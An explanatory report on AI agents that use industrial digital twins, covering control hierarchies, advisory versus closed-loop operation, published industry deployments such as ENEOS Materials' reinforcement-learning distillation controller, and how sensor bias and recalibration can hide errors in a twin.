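# AI agents that act on industrial digital twins: fidelity, error and oversight

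## Digital twins, plant control and AI agents

A digital twin is a computer simulation of one particular plant, machine or process, kept up to date with measurements from its physical counterpart. While an ordinary simulation might describe a type of pump, a twin describes one pump on one production line, including its current wear. Engineers use twins to monitor equipment, predict when parts will fail and try out changes before making them. AI agents, which are programs that choose actions towards a goal and can carry them out through tools or control systems, now use twins too. They learn in twins, search them for better operating conditions and test actions in them before anything changes in the plant.

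The term "digital twin" emerged around 2010 from planning work at NASA, according to the US National Academies' study *Foundational Research Gaps and Future Directions for Digital Twins* (2024). NASA's engineers meant a very detailed simulation of a single vehicle that would use sensor data and maintenance history to mirror the life of its "flying twin". The term later spread to factories, power grids and chemical plants, and its meaning became looser.

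### What makes a simulation a twin

Take a stirred tank that holds 1,000 kg of a watery liquid. Cold liquid enters at 20 °C at half a kilogram per second, a steam coil heats it, and warm liquid leaves at the same rate. If little heat escapes through the walls, the temperature T in the tank follows an energy balance:

M · c · dT/dt = F · c · (Tin − T) + Q

M is the mass in the tank, c is the heat needed to warm one kilogram by one degree (about 4.2 kJ for water), F is the flow, Tin is the temperature of the incoming liquid and Q is the heat from the coil. At a steady 70 °C the left side is zero, so the coil must deliver 0.5 × 4.2 × 50 = 105 kW.

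An engineer who runs this equation on a laptop has a simulation of the tank. Whether it is also a twin depends on how data move between the simulation and the tank. The usual classification, from *Digital Twin in manufacturing* (Kritzinger, Karner and colleagues, 2018), has three grades.

| | Plant to simulation | Simulation to plant | With the heated tank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital model | By hand | By hand | An engineer types in figures from the design drawings |
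| Digital shadow | Automatic | By hand | Live readings of flow and temperature correct the simulation |
| Digital twin, strict sense | Automatic | Automatic | The result also changes the temperature that the tank must hold |

When Kritzinger and colleagues sorted the manufacturing literature this way, they found little on twins in the strict sense and more on models and shadows. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling & Simulation in Digital Twins* (Zech and David, 2026) uses the strict sense and classes a system without the return path as a shadow. The National Academies also require a flow in both directions, but they allow the return path to run through a person who reads the prediction and makes the change. Several experts told their committee that the term has no agreed definition. Marketers use it for all three grades, including simulations that have never received a live measurement,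 so a product's name doesn't show what data links it has.

The incoming measurements matter most for an agent, so the broad sense of "twin" is the useful one. In this sense, a twin is a simulation of a particular plant that is kept up to date with measured data, whether its results return to the plant automatically or through an operator.

Engineers can build the simulation inside a twin from physical equations, fit a statistical model or neural network to plant records, or combine the two approaches. Zech and David describe a twin of a port structure in which a detailed physical simulation, too slow for live use, generated the data to train a neural network. The network then predicted the behaviour of the whole structure from sensor readings in real time. A fast model that stands in for a slower simulation is called a surrogate. Surrogates matter to agents because an agent may need many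 thousands of simulated runs, which would take too long at an hour per run.

### The layers of a plant

The lowest level of a plant's control system consists of the devices that measure or act on the process directly, such as a temperature sensor in a tank and a valve on its steam line. The next level up is a local controller, a small industrial computer that compares the measured temperature with a target value, called the setpoint, and opens or closes the valve to reduce the difference, or error. Most local controllers use a simple rule called PID, which responds to the current error, its accumulated sum and its rate of change.

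The next layer up is the supervisory part of the control system. It gathers readings from many local controllers, shows them on screens in a control room and sends setpoints down. An operator who wants the tank at 70 °C enters that number here. The US standards institute NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) describes such control loops as nested, with cycle times from milliseconds to minutes. Above that, site-wide planning software schedules production, stores years of measurements and calculates how much warm liquid the plant needs today. Business systems form the top layer.

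Sources divide plant control into layers differently. AIChE's *Understand Advanced Process Control* (2016), from the American chemical engineers' institute, counts four tiers, while the Purdue model, a standard map of industrial networks, numbers its levels from 0 to 5. Skogestad's *Plant-Wide Control Approach* (2011) gives the clearest statement of the principle they share, which is that the layers work on different time scales and each passes its decisions down as setpoints for the layer below. The lower layers keep the plant stable from second to second, while the upper layers adjust its operation to increase profit over hours and days.

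Large plants and commercial aircraft run on hierarchies of quite simple controllers. One large optimiser running everything would do better in theory, but in the lecture slides *Plantwide process control*, Skogestad lists the practical problems: nobody has a good enough model of the whole plant, the optimisation is complex and slow, and the result copes badly with uncertainty. Even model predictive control, a technique from the 1970s that repeatedly simulates the near future and picks the best next moves, is still used mostly in refineries and petrochemical plants. Skogestad considers machine learning unrealistic for process control because it needs so much data and can start only once the plant has been running. A digital twin partly answers the objection about data, since a simulation can produce as much as anyone wants, but those data are only as good as the simulation.

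An agent normally joins this hierarchy at the supervisory layer. Suppose it concludes that the tank should run at 75 °C, because the next stage of the process works faster with warmer liquid. Its setpoint enters where the operator's would, and the local controller then opens the steam valve until the sensor reads 75. Holding that temperature takes 115.5 kW, a tenth more than before. The local controller has no means of judging whether 75 is a sensible number. It will pursue a bad setpoint as steadily as a good one. (An agent can also replace the local controller and move the valve itself, which removes one layer of ordinary engineering between its output and the steam.)

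Suppose also that the product spoils above 80 °C. Skogestad calls the distance between a limit and the setpoint the back-off, and treats it as a safety margin that reduces profit with every degree when the best operating point lies at the limit. Moving the setpoint from 70 to 75 °C halves the back-off, from 10 °C to 5 °C. In a well-run plant, much of the profit an optimiser can add comes from trimming such margins, which are there to absorb errors.

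The safety instrumented system is separate from all these layers. It has its own sensors, logic and valves, and it brings the plant to a safe state when a limit is crossed. On the tank, it might shut off the steam at 95 °C. According to NIST, companies often keep this system independent so that it still works if the ordinary controls fail, though some modern designs integrate the two. Its limits are set to prevent danger rather than protect product quality, so it would not act at 85 °C, even though the product in the tank would be spoiled.

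### Two kinds of agent

The word "agent" covers two quite different technologies in industrial work, and results for one are weak evidence about the other.

A reinforcement-learning controller learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. For the tank, the reward might be the value of the product minus the cost of feed and steam, with a heavy penalty for every minute above 80 °C. Apart from the penalty, this is Skogestad's cost function for a whole plant with the sign reversed. Early in training, the controller's moves are more or less random. The learning algorithm raises the probability of moves that earned more reward, and after many simulated days it produces a policy, which is a function that takes in measurements and outputs a setpoint or a valve position. The policy doesn't include an explanation of its outputs. It is usually learned from a simulator, so flaws in the simulator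 or the reward can carry over into the policy.

*Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (Xia, 2026), a doctoral thesis from Stuttgart, describes how a language-model agent turns a task into a command. Software combines the task, a description of the plant's current state and a fixed set of instructions into one prompt. The model produces text in an agreed format, and ordinary code converts that text into a command. Unlike a reinforcement-learning policy, such an agent can take a plain-language request that no engineer foresaw.

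Xia tested the idea on a modular production system with transport robots and robot arms. In 50 test cases, the agents turned a user's request into an error-free, executable plan 88% of the time. A second prototype reacted to events as they happened, and Xia scored its commands against reference answers in 100 cases. Without extra training, GPT-4o gave the correct command in 81% of them and the much smaller Llama-3-8B in 37%. Training on recorded pairs of events and commands raised the larger models' scores to between 95 and 100%. These models are several generations old, and current ones would probably do better. A more lasting limitation is that agreement with a reference command shows that an agent picked the right step on a production line, but shows little about whether it can find a good temperature for a tank.

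Language models and trained policies also fail in different ways. *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, guidance from nine government agencies led by the US and Australian cyber-security authorities, CISA and ASD's ACSC, points out that developers usually build randomness into language models, so the same input can yield different outputs, and that the models sometimes fabricate plausible but false information. A trained policy usually gives the same output for the same measurements, but it can fail without any visible sign in conditions its training didn't cover. The guidance places predictive machine learning typically at Purdue levels 0 to 3, close to the process, and language models at the business levels, 4 and 5, perhaps working on exported plant data. The language models in Xia's prototypes reach much lower levels. Some systems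 combine the two approaches, with a language model that takes the request and calls a numerical optimiser to find the setpoint.

### Advisory mode and closed loop

In advisory mode, the agent recommends a change and a person decides whether to make it. For example, the control-room screen might show a proposed temperature of 75 °C, perhaps with a predicted gain, and the operator enters the number or ignores it. In closed-loop mode, the agent's output goes to the plant without a person approving each change.

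The term "closed loop" can be confusing because it has two meanings. To a control engineer, and in NIST's guide, it means any arrangement in which measurements feed back into control. In that sense, the tank's temperature controller has run in closed loop since it was installed, even if a person chose every setpoint. When applied to agents, the term refers to whether a person must approve their actions.

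A plant can also combine the two modes. The National Academies describe decisions that a person and a twin share as a team, and a plant could let an agent set the tank temperature anywhere between 68 and 72 °C but require an operator's approval for anything outside that range. The speed of the process limits which actions an operator can approve. Liquid spends about 33 minutes in the tank on average (1,000 kg at half a kilogram per second), so an operator has time to consider a new setpoint but could not approve each movement of the steam valve. Under the strict definition, a twin that serves a purely advisory agent is only a digital shadow, even if the simulation and the agent are identical to those in a closed-loop plant.

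### What the twin does for the agent

A twin can do four jobs for an agent, and a single installation may use it for several.

Engineers can use a digital twin to train an AI agent. Reinforcement learning requires trying bad moves as well as good ones, and plant managers don't want an untrained controller doing that with real product. Zech and David add that a simulator can produce rare events, such as safety-critical failures, that engineers could hardly stage in reality. They acknowledge that software trained in simulation often performs worse in the real world, a problem known as the sim-to-real gap. They expect a twin's live link to narrow the gap, because engineers can test and adjust the trained agent on the physical equipment. They infer this from how twins work, and their chapter includes no measurements of the effect in a running plant.

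The twin can also forecast what-if cases. For example, an agent already in operation asks the twin for the tank's temperature over the next two hours at setpoints of 72, 75 and 78 °C, then picks the setpoint with the best predicted result. Xia showed that the loop could run in a small demonstration where language-model agents adjusted a simulated mixing process step by step. Xia warns that if the simulation omits or distorts part of the physics, the agents can arrive at settings that look plausible but are physically invalid, and that such settings need validation in real experiments.

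A digital twin can help to find an action by forecasting its effects, but it can also check an action that the agent or an operator has already chosen. For example, if the choice is 75 °C, separate software runs that change in the simulation and blocks it from reaching the plant if the predicted temperature exceeds 80 °C.

The twin's last job, as a source of plant knowledge, matters mainly to language-model agents. A general-purpose model has no information about which valve feeds which tank. In Xia's design, the twin supplies this knowledge through a representation, which is a structured description of the equipment and its current state, and a set of services, which are functions the agent may call. If the description lists a valve that a maintenance crew has removed, the agent will plan as if it were still there.

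In all four jobs, the agent relies on the simulation to represent the plant. Suppose that scale has built up on the tank's steam coil, so that it can deliver at most 110 kW, but the twin still models a clean coil. The agent chooses a setpoint of 75 °C because the twin reaches it easily. In the plant, the temperature stops near 72 °C with the steam valve fully open, and the controller cannot add more heat when a colder batch of liquid arrives. How far can the twin differ from the plant, for which quantities and in which conditions, before it is a mistake to act on the simulation?

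## How industrial firms use twins and agents today

Companies that pair agents with twins rarely publish a figure for how closely the simulation matches the plant. They control the risk mainly by limiting what the agent may change. At some sites, an agent can only propose a factory layout, which engineers must build. At others, it investigates faults or drafts a production plan for a person to approve. A few plants let an agent move valves without human approval. The best documented is a chemical plant in Japan, where engineers gave the agent that authority in stages over about a year and a half. Nearly everything public about such projects comes from the firms that sell the systems or from their customers.

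### Design changes

PepsiCo is working with the German industrial group Siemens and the chipmaker NVIDIA to turn some of its US factories and warehouses into detailed 3D simulations. Siemens' software, Digital Twin Composer, combines engineering data with live data from machines and displays the result using NVIDIA's Omniverse simulation libraries. According to Siemens (2026), the twins can include every machine, conveyor, pallet route and operator path, and AI agents use them to simulate, test and refine changes before anyone alters the building. The agents produce designs but can't change anything in the factory themselves. PepsiCo's teams validate new configurations in the simulation first.

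The twin here is used to forecast the effects of possible changes. For example, an agent might move a simulated palletising machine closer to the filling line and read off the predicted number of cases per hour. If the simulation left out how often a conveyor jams, that prediction would be too high, and PepsiCo might discover the expensive mistake only after paying for the move. People would have had plenty of time to catch the error before then.

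The headline result is a 20% rise in throughput. In its launch announcement of January 2026, Siemens attributes the rise only to an "initial deployment", but in a blog post from the same month it says the rise happened at one US Gatorade plant within three months. Siemens doesn't define throughput in either text, give the plant's earlier output or say whether anything else changed there in those months.

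It is also unclear how much the agents contributed. Siemens credits "teams" with finding and validating the new configurations within weeks, and says PepsiCo can now add AI-driven capabilities over time. PepsiCo's own announcement, *PepsiCo Announces Industry-First AI and Digital Twin Collaboration with Siemens and NVIDIA*, uses the same wording. Engineers with a good simulation and no agents might have found the same layout.

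The other figures are even less reliable. PepsiCo estimates a 10 to 15% saving in capital spending. Siemens also claims that the agents identify up to 90% of potential issues before any physical change, but checking this would require counting the issues the agents missed. At launch, only selected customers had access to the software.

### Investigation and advice

NVIDIA's Factory Operations Blueprint, or FOX, is designed for factories that are already running. It is a reference design, a set of software parts and instructions that developers can use to build a "factory manager" agent. A language model interprets the task and hands parts of it to specialist agents. In an example from a circuit board assembly line (NVIDIA, 2026), an optical inspection machine flags a suspect board, and a visual inspection agent examines it again. A fleet agent sends a robot to carry the board to the repair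 station, while another agent searches the machines' data for the cause. The result is a PDF report with the evidence and a recommended fix.

In this example, the agent can have a board moved but only recommends the change to the line. Other factories may set different limits, since FOX lets developers define which decisions need an operator's review. The twin has a fairly small role. NVIDIA demonstrated the robot transport with Isaac Sim, its robot simulator, and a factory can also choose to display its live data in a twin. In November 2026, developers still had to request early access.

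When NVIDIA launched FOX in Taipei earlier in the year, it named four Taiwanese manufacturers as the first users. Foxconn is building a system that connects hundreds of specialised agents and gives managers answers and action plans. The company projects an 80% improvement in the time needed to find a fault's root cause, 15% higher labour productivity and 10% fewer machine failures. Pegatron estimates that better coordination of its robots will cut the cost of standby equipment by 15%. All of these figures are projections that NVIDIA published at the launch.

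Advantech, another of the four, has given its agent more authority. The company says the agent already manages heating, cooling and lighting in its own factories autonomously, and projects a 10% cut in energy use. The agent is a language-model system that acts on real equipment, but it controls the building rather than the production process, so an error would probably mean a cold hall or a larger energy bill. NVIDIA doesn't mention any simulation that tests the agent's choices before it acts.

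Siemens' electronics factory in Erlangen, Germany, makes over a thousand different products a year, so planners often have to fit a rush order into a full schedule. When orders arrive, an agent generates several production plans and shows the planners how each would perform. The proposals are then tested on a twin of the whole factory before they take effect, according to the Italian trade article *Siemens, processi più efficienti e flessibili con l'AI e i digital twin* (Innovation Post). A person makes the final decision on the plan in dialogue with the agents, according to *Industrie* (2026), a report by the German news agency dpa.

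Erlangen's 20% figure, unlike PepsiCo's, refers to costs. Siemens says the factory could save "up to" 20%, and dpa-AFX's *Siemens Partners With NVIDIA On AI-driven Factories* (2026) calls the savings "potential". Siemens has not said how much the factory has actually saved.

A separate Erlangen project uses twins to train inspection software. Each time a circuit board's design changed, staff used to stop production for several hours to teach the inspection system what a good board looked like. NVIDIA's software now generates realistic images of good and faulty boards from the design data, so the system can learn before the first board exists. Siemens says this cuts engineering work by up to 85%. Errors in the images could make the system reject good boards or pass bad ones, but staff can check its results against real boards once production starts.

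Large suppliers to the process industries are selling similar advisory tools. Emerson (2026) announced on 1 December that its language-model assistant, AVA, can now work with two established programs: HYSYS, which simulates chemical processes, and Unified PIMS, which plans refinery production. An engineer can ask AVA why a simulation fails to converge on a solution, and a planner can ask it to compare crude oil purchases. The user directs the work and acts on the result. The announcement contains no performance figures.

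AVEVA, an industrial software company, takes a similar approach in its current products. In March 2026 it described simulation software for designing the liquid cooling of data centres, and control-room software that helps operators trace faults and recommends actions. AVEVA (2026) says a tool that uses agents to build twins is due in the first quarter of 2027. Its chief product officer, Rob McGreevy, expects agents to work mostly in advisory mode for the foreseeable future, with full autonomy only in narrow, highly repetitive tasks. His comments appear in *Pairing industrial AI autonomy and human control* (2026), an MIT Technology Review Insights article produced in partnership with AVEVA. His caution deserves some weight because a software vendor gains little by underselling its technology.

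AVEVA has tried something more ambitious in simulation. Its engineers connected Raptor, NVIDIA's reinforcement-learning software, to a physics-based simulator of a distillation process that separates propane from lighter gases. A large change in the incoming feed can upset this process so badly that an operator has to take over. The agent learned to control two liquid levels and the heat supplied to the distillation column. NVIDIA reports in *Spotlight*, an undated article, that the agent stabilised the process twice as fast as a manual operator. NVIDIA doesn't describe the operator or the test conditions, and AVEVA had not yet run a pilot with a customer at the time.

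### From simulator to valves at ENEOS Materials

ENEOS Materials has taken a distillation agent from a simulator into a working plant. At the company's synthetic rubber plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, one column purifies butadiene, a raw material for rubber. The column runs partly on steam and partly on a varying supply of waste heat from other processes. Operators wanted to use as much waste heat as possible while holding the liquid level steady, because fluctuations can harm product quality. Neither PID controllers nor the plant's advanced process control (the family of methods that includes model predictive control) managed this. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* reports that operators therefore adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes. Yokogawa, which supplied the agent, sponsored the article.

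Yokogawa also makes the plant's control system. It began the project in August 2020 with the team that ran the column, which then belonged to the chemical company JSR. They first built a simulator from plant data. Yokogawa's reinforcement-learning algorithm, FKDPP, then used the simulator to learn a policy for the two valves. In Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Kenji Hasegawa, a Yokogawa vice president, said the training took about 30 learning trials. That is a small number for reinforcement learning and would make it practical to train on a slow, detailed simulator.

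Engineers then tested the policy on past records and live measurements from the column. This can expose absurd outputs, but past records don't show how the column would have responded to moves no operator made. When the policy's behaviour was hard to explain or the energy saving was unclear, the engineers went back to training. They also checked that the policy worked with the plant's alarms and safety systems.

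For the next six months, the agent ran in advisory mode, and operators typed the valve settings they accepted into the control system. The column was slow enough for this to work, since people had already been adjusting it every 15 minutes. The team could see how the real column responded to the agent's choices while a person could still reject each one. But rejected settings never reached the column, so this stage provides little evidence about the agent's most unusual moves. The companies' accounts don't include the number of recommendations operators rejected.

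The agent began controlling the column directly on 17 January 2022. The companies had agreed to call the test a success if the agent ran the column for at least 30 days. It did so for 35 days, or 840 hours, until the plant closed for scheduled maintenance on 21 February. At their old pace, operators would have made about 3,400 rounds of adjustments in that time. According to ENEOS, nobody had to take over and all the product met its specification.

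The agent could act only within rule-based limits. The existing alarms and interlocks (automatic blocks on dangerous actions) stayed active, and operators could switch the agent off and return to ordinary control. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, told Yokogawa's 2026 user conference that "the AI model was never the only safety barrier".

Some operators were uneasy, though. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, an interview with the plant's staff, one of them recalls that operators phoned several times during the 35 days to ask whether they could stop the agent. It was moving the valves in ways they had never considered. The staff also say in the interview that they had "no worries at all", since they could always go back to normal operation.

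The agent resumed work after the shutdown and ran for most of the following year, while outdoor temperatures varied by about 40 °C. ENEOS officially adopted it in March 2023. In their joint announcement (Yokogawa, 2023), the companies cite as a sign of robustness that the same model could stay in use after the plant was modified during a maintenance shutdown. But in the later interview article, Yokogawa writes that a new version, with changes based on data from the first test, took over in April 2022. Both accounts could be true if they refer to different shutdowns, or if the old version would have worked but the new one was better. The published accounts don't establish that the same model, unchanged, worked on the modified plant.

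The best-known result, a 40% cut in steam compared with manual control, comes from the same announcement. According to a footnote, the baseline is the steam that the plant previously used to maintain the liquid level, not its total steam consumption. For example, if a plant used 100 tonnes of steam an hour, including 5 to maintain the level, a 40% cut in those 5 tonnes would save 2% of the total. The companies don't give the amount in tonnes or explain how they allowed for differences in weather, feed or production rate between the two periods.

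The agent's savings also look somewhat larger because they were measured against manual control. Sakura's team looked for a process that still needed frequent manual work, and didn't want to replace conventional controllers that already worked well. An operator who returns to the valves every 15 minutes probably has to leave a wider margin than any automatic controller would. The agent would save less on a column that already had a good conventional controller.

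The agent's long service is better evidence than the percentage. Sakura said that by 2026 it had run for more than four years, including regular shutdowns, without problems caused by the model. He was speaking at the vendor's conference, but a manufacturer would have little reason to keep a controller for four years if it regularly spoiled product, especially when the staff could switch it off. In the interview with Yokogawa, the staff said the agent kept the level within 5% of its target and that they hoped to reduce this to 2%.

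Yokogawa has since turned the method into a standard product. Version R7.02 of its CENTUM control system went on sale on 19 November 2026 with built-in AI functions, according to the company's Japanese announcement (Yokogawa, 2026). Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026) reports that the agent runs inside the field controller, the same computer that runs the PID loops, and that operators monitor it from their usual screens. This source is a machine-written French news summary, so these details are less certain than the release itself.

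### Several agents at Fadhili

At ENEOS, one agent controls two valves. In October 2025, Yokogawa announced a larger installation at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Several coordinated agents, trained with the same FKDPP algorithm, directly control the unit that removes acid gases from natural gas. In such a unit, an amine solution absorbs hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide from the gas, and steam then heats the solution to drive them out so that the plant can reuse it. Circulating less solution saves steam and pumping power, but leaves less spare capacity if the incoming gas becomes more acidic.

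Yokogawa again trained the agents in a simulator and evaluated them before connecting them to the control system. The project had three phases, each optimising more sections of the unit, until the agents controlled its core process. The engineers at Fadhili gave the agents more authority by adding equipment, while those at ENEOS kept the same two valves and removed the person who approved each move. Yokogawa doesn't mention a period at Fadhili when operators entered the agents' values by hand. Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant* adds that the plant's interlocks remained fully intact.

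Yokogawa (2025) reported initial results of 10 to 15% less amine and steam use, about 5% less power use and far fewer manual interventions. The company did not define the baseline or the length of the comparison, or explain whether "amine usage" meant the amount in circulation or the amount the plant had to replace, which are quite different savings. A detailed evaluation was still under way, and neither company seems to have published its results since. The percentages are smaller than the 40% at ENEOS, but they may represent more energy, because acid gas removal is one of the most energy-intensive parts of a gas plant.

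An agent can also control equipment directly without a twin. Rockwell Automation (2026) reports that software from its partner Actemium selects and switches the compressors, condensers and evaporators in the refrigeration system of a frozen french fry producer. Rockwell credits the software with a 17% gain in energy efficiency, worth an estimated $130,000 a year per site. The software ranks combinations of machines by their measured performance, and Rockwell doesn't mention a simulation. Direct control without a twin is easier to do safely when the agent chooses among machines the plant already runs and a poor choice mostly wastes electricity.

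### How far the evidence goes

None of these companies cites an outside measurement of its results. Some of the numbers, such as the 840 hours at ENEOS, describe events that plant staff could hardly have mistaken. The percentages depend on a choice of baseline that only the companies can check. Many of the figures for advisory agents are forecasts or upper limits rather than measurements.

The companies don't report any failed or abandoned projects either. Firms seldom announce that they have cancelled a pilot, so the published cases are probably a favourable sample, and we can't use them to estimate how often such projects fail. AVEVA's distillation agent might now be in use at a refinery, or the pilots might have gone badly.

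Data on adoption is just as limited. In a 2026 survey by the Manufacturing Leadership Council, a US industry group, 66% of manufacturers said they used or planned to use agentic AI in their operations, and 40% expected some degree of factory autonomy by 2030. The 66% figure, as reported by MIT Technology Review Insights, combines current users with firms that only have plans, and it doesn't separate agents that control equipment from those that write maintenance reports. Yokogawa's decision to include AI control in CENTUM could spread the technology quickly, since more than 30,000 CENTUM systems have been installed since 1975, according to Le Fil IA. But a plant that wants to follow ENEOS would still need a simulator of its own process, and probably months of testing.

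The agents known to control real production processes are reinforcement-learning controllers with narrow tasks. They have run at ENEOS since 2022 and at Fadhili since 2025. Language-model agents mostly investigate, plan and advise, although Advantech's control building systems. The known examples of language-model agents controlling production equipment are demonstrations, such as NVIDIA's circuit-board line and Xia's laboratory prototypes.

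The plants that give agents the most authority appear to use twins the least during operation. The agents at ENEOS and Fadhili were trained and evaluated in a simulator, but Yokogawa doesn't describe using it to check their actions during operation. Erlangen tests proposals in a twin, but a person makes the final decision. None of the companies describes a plant where an agent proposes an action, a live twin checks it and the control system carries it out without a person's approval.

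## Keeping the twin in step with the plant

A twin starts to go out of date as soon as engineers finish it. Scale builds up on heating coils, instruments drift out of calibration, and maintenance crews fit pumps that differ slightly from the old ones. The twin's software has to follow these changes using the plant's own measurements. It collects and time-stamps the readings, reconciles those that conflict, estimates what no sensor measures, adjusts the model's parameters and checks for growing error. This process handles random noise well but steady errors much less well, because the software uses the same readings both to correct the twin and to judge whether it is correct.

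### Collecting and reconciling readings

Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* that sensors sample at different rates and sometimes drop out. Timing errors can look like modelling errors. If the steam fails while the heated tank is at 70 °C, the temperature falls by about 1.5 °C in the first minute. A twin that combines the new valve position with a thermometer reading from a minute earlier will find a gap of about 1.5 °C between its prediction and the reading, although the model and the thermometer are both fine. Each reading therefore needs a timestamp showing when the instrument took it, so that the software can compare it with the prediction for that moment.

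The software also removes obvious outliers and smooths noise, but smoothing adds delay. In *Ground-Truth-Aware Stress Testing of a Closed-Loop Smart-Building Digital Twin*, Saad Saoud (2026) simulated a building that increases its ventilation when carbon dioxide reaches 1,000 parts per million. When the controller used raw sensor readings, 2.6% of its decisions differed from those of an ideal controller that had the true values. Using the median of the last three readings raised this to 6.3%, because the median lagged behind the true value near the threshold.

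Some readings contradict each other. Suppose the tank's inlet meter shows 0.50 kg/s and its outlet meter shows 0.53 kg/s, while the level stays constant. The two flows must be equal, so at least one meter is wrong. Data reconciliation finds the smallest adjustments that make the flows balance, and it adjusts the less precise meter's reading more. If the outlet meter's error variance is four times the inlet meter's, the reconciled flow is 0.506 kg/s. That estimate is sensible if both errors are random. If the outlet meter is broken, though, the calculation has shifted a correct reading towards a false one, so engineers try to find and discard gross errors first.

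### Estimating the plant's state

Plants have many quantities that no instrument measures. Chen and colleagues describe a twin that infers the temperatures inside a power-cable joint from the current, the air temperature and the heat-transfer conditions, because nobody can install sensors there. Even where a sensor exists, its reading contains noise, so the model's prediction may add useful information.

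The standard way to combine the two is the Kalman filter, which dates from around 1960 and takes its name from the engineer Rudolf Kálmán. For a single quantity it needs only three formulas:

K = P / (P + R)

new estimate = prediction + K · (reading − prediction)

new variance = (1 − K) · P

P is the variance of the prediction, meaning its expected squared error, and R is the variance of the sensor. The gain K, which lies between 0 and 1, determines how far the estimate moves from the prediction towards the reading.

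Suppose the twin predicts that the tank is at 80 °C with a variance of 4, and the sensor reads 84 °C with a variance of 1. The gain is 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8, so the new estimate is 80 + 0.8 × 4 = 83.2 °C. Its variance is 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, lower than either source's variance. The correction matters because the product in this tank spoils above 80 °C, and the new estimate is 3.2 °C over that limit.

The model then predicts the temperature at the time of the next reading. The variance of the estimate grows in the meantime because the model is imperfect. If it grows by 3.2, it is back at 4 and the gain is again 0.8. When the twin estimates several quantities, matrices replace the single numbers, and a reading of one quantity can correct the estimates of others. For example, an unexpectedly low tank temperature might lower the estimated temperature of the incoming liquid, which has no sensor.

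### When a sensor reads low

The formulas assume that the sensor's errors average out to zero. Suppose instead that the tank is at a constant 80 °C, the twin's estimate is correct, and the thermometer begins to read 3 °C low for good. The twin uses a very simple model in which the temperature stays put unless a measurement shows otherwise. With the gain at 0.8, this happens:

| Reading | Prediction (°C) | Sensor (°C) | Gap (°C) | New estimate (°C) |
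|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.00 | 77.00 | −3.00 | 77.60 |
| 2 | 77.60 | 77.00 | −0.60 | 77.12 |
| 3 | 77.12 | 77.00 | −0.12 | 77.02 |
| 4 | 77.02 | 77.00 | −0.02 | 77.00 |

After four readings the twin and the sensor agree almost perfectly, but both are wrong by 3 °C. An engineer who judges the twin by the gap between prediction and reading will think it is working well. The calculated variance doesn't reveal the error either. It is 0.8 after every reading because its formula doesn't include the readings.

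A slow drift is even harder to see. If the thermometer is read every minute and drifts steadily down by 3 °C over a month, the drift never adds as much as a thousandth of a degree to the gap, so ordinary noise hides it completely.

An agent working from this estimate would conclude that it has 3 °C of room below the spoilage limit, when it has none. The local controller uses the same thermometer, so it would hold the liquid 3 °C above any setpoint the agent chose. (A safety system that shared the thermometer would be wrong by the same amount.)

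Sensor errors don't always do this much harm. When Saad Saoud raised the sensor drift in the simulated building to eight times its normal level, the controller that used raw readings made a different decision from the ideal one 7% of the time, but air quality, energy use and comfort hardly changed. The drift varied randomly in both directions, and the unnecessary and missed interventions largely cancelled out. Saad Saoud didn't test a permanent bias and warns that it may be more damaging.

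### One gap, several causes

A physics-based twin has a better chance of exposing the bad thermometer. Suppose the setpoint is 75 °C and the thermometer reads 3 °C low. The controller opens the steam valve until the reading is 75 °C, but the liquid is then actually at 78 °C and the coil is delivering 121.8 kW. The twin calculates the heat from the valve position. If it runs the tank's energy balance forward without corrections from the thermometer, it predicts 78 °C, and the 3 °C gap between the prediction and the reading persists.

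The gap shows that something is wrong, but at least three different faults would produce exactly the same valve position, flow and temperature reading.

| Cause | What is wrong | True temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Drifting sensor | The thermometer reads 3 °C low | 78 °C |
| Ageing heat exchanger | Scale on the coil cuts the heat at each valve position by about 5% | 75 °C |
| Wrong parameter | The liquid needs about 5% more heat per degree than the twin assumes | 75 °C |

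The product is 2 °C from spoiling in the first case and 5 °C from it in the other two.

Changing the operating conditions can narrow this down. If the operator lowers the setpoint to 50 °C, the bad thermometer still produces a gap of 3 °C, while scale on the coil produces one of about 1.6 °C, because its effect shrinks with the amount of heat. But no such experiment can separate the scaled coil from the wrong parameter. If V is the valve opening and k is the heat the coil delivers per unit of opening, the energy balance becomes:

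dT/dt = (F / M) · (Tin − T) + (k / (M · c)) · V

The coil's performance k and the liquid's heat capacity c appear only as the ratio k/c. A 5% fall in k and a matching rise in c give identical temperatures at every moment, so even years of data on temperature, flow and valve position could not distinguish them. Chen and colleagues call this a problem of structural identifiability. They add that even parameters that are identifiable in theory may be hard to estimate if the plant's operation varies too little, and most operators aim for steady operation. Adding a steam meter would show whether the coil is delivering less heat, and adding a second thermometer would reveal errors in the first.

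Without such instruments, engineers have to decide in advance which part of the system they trust. *Reusing Model Validation Methods for the Continuous Validation of Digital Twins* (2025) distinguishes fault detection, which looks for faults in the plant, from twin validation, which looks for faults in the model, although both can compare the same predictions with the same measurements. *Data-Driven Supervision of a Thermal-Hydraulic Process Towards a Physics-Based Digital Twin* (2026) treats any gap larger than sensor noise and approximation error as a change in one of the plant's components. That rule is reasonable for a well-maintained test rig, but on the tank with the bad thermometer, engineers following it would mistake the thermometer's error for scale on the coil and descale it unnecessarily.

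### How recalibration can hide a fault

Many twins recalibrate themselves. A common method is to add uncertain parameters, such as k, to the quantities that the Kalman filter estimates, so that each gap between prediction and reading also adjusts the parameter slightly. Chen and colleagues consider this the way to keep a model current with the least effort, since it changes only a few numbers and leaves the model's structure unchanged.

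If scale is building up on the coil, recalibration lowers k week by week and keeps the predictions accurate, as engineers want. But it also removes the growing gap between prediction and measurement that would have shown the coil needed cleaning, so nobody may notice the scale until the coil can no longer hold the setpoint.

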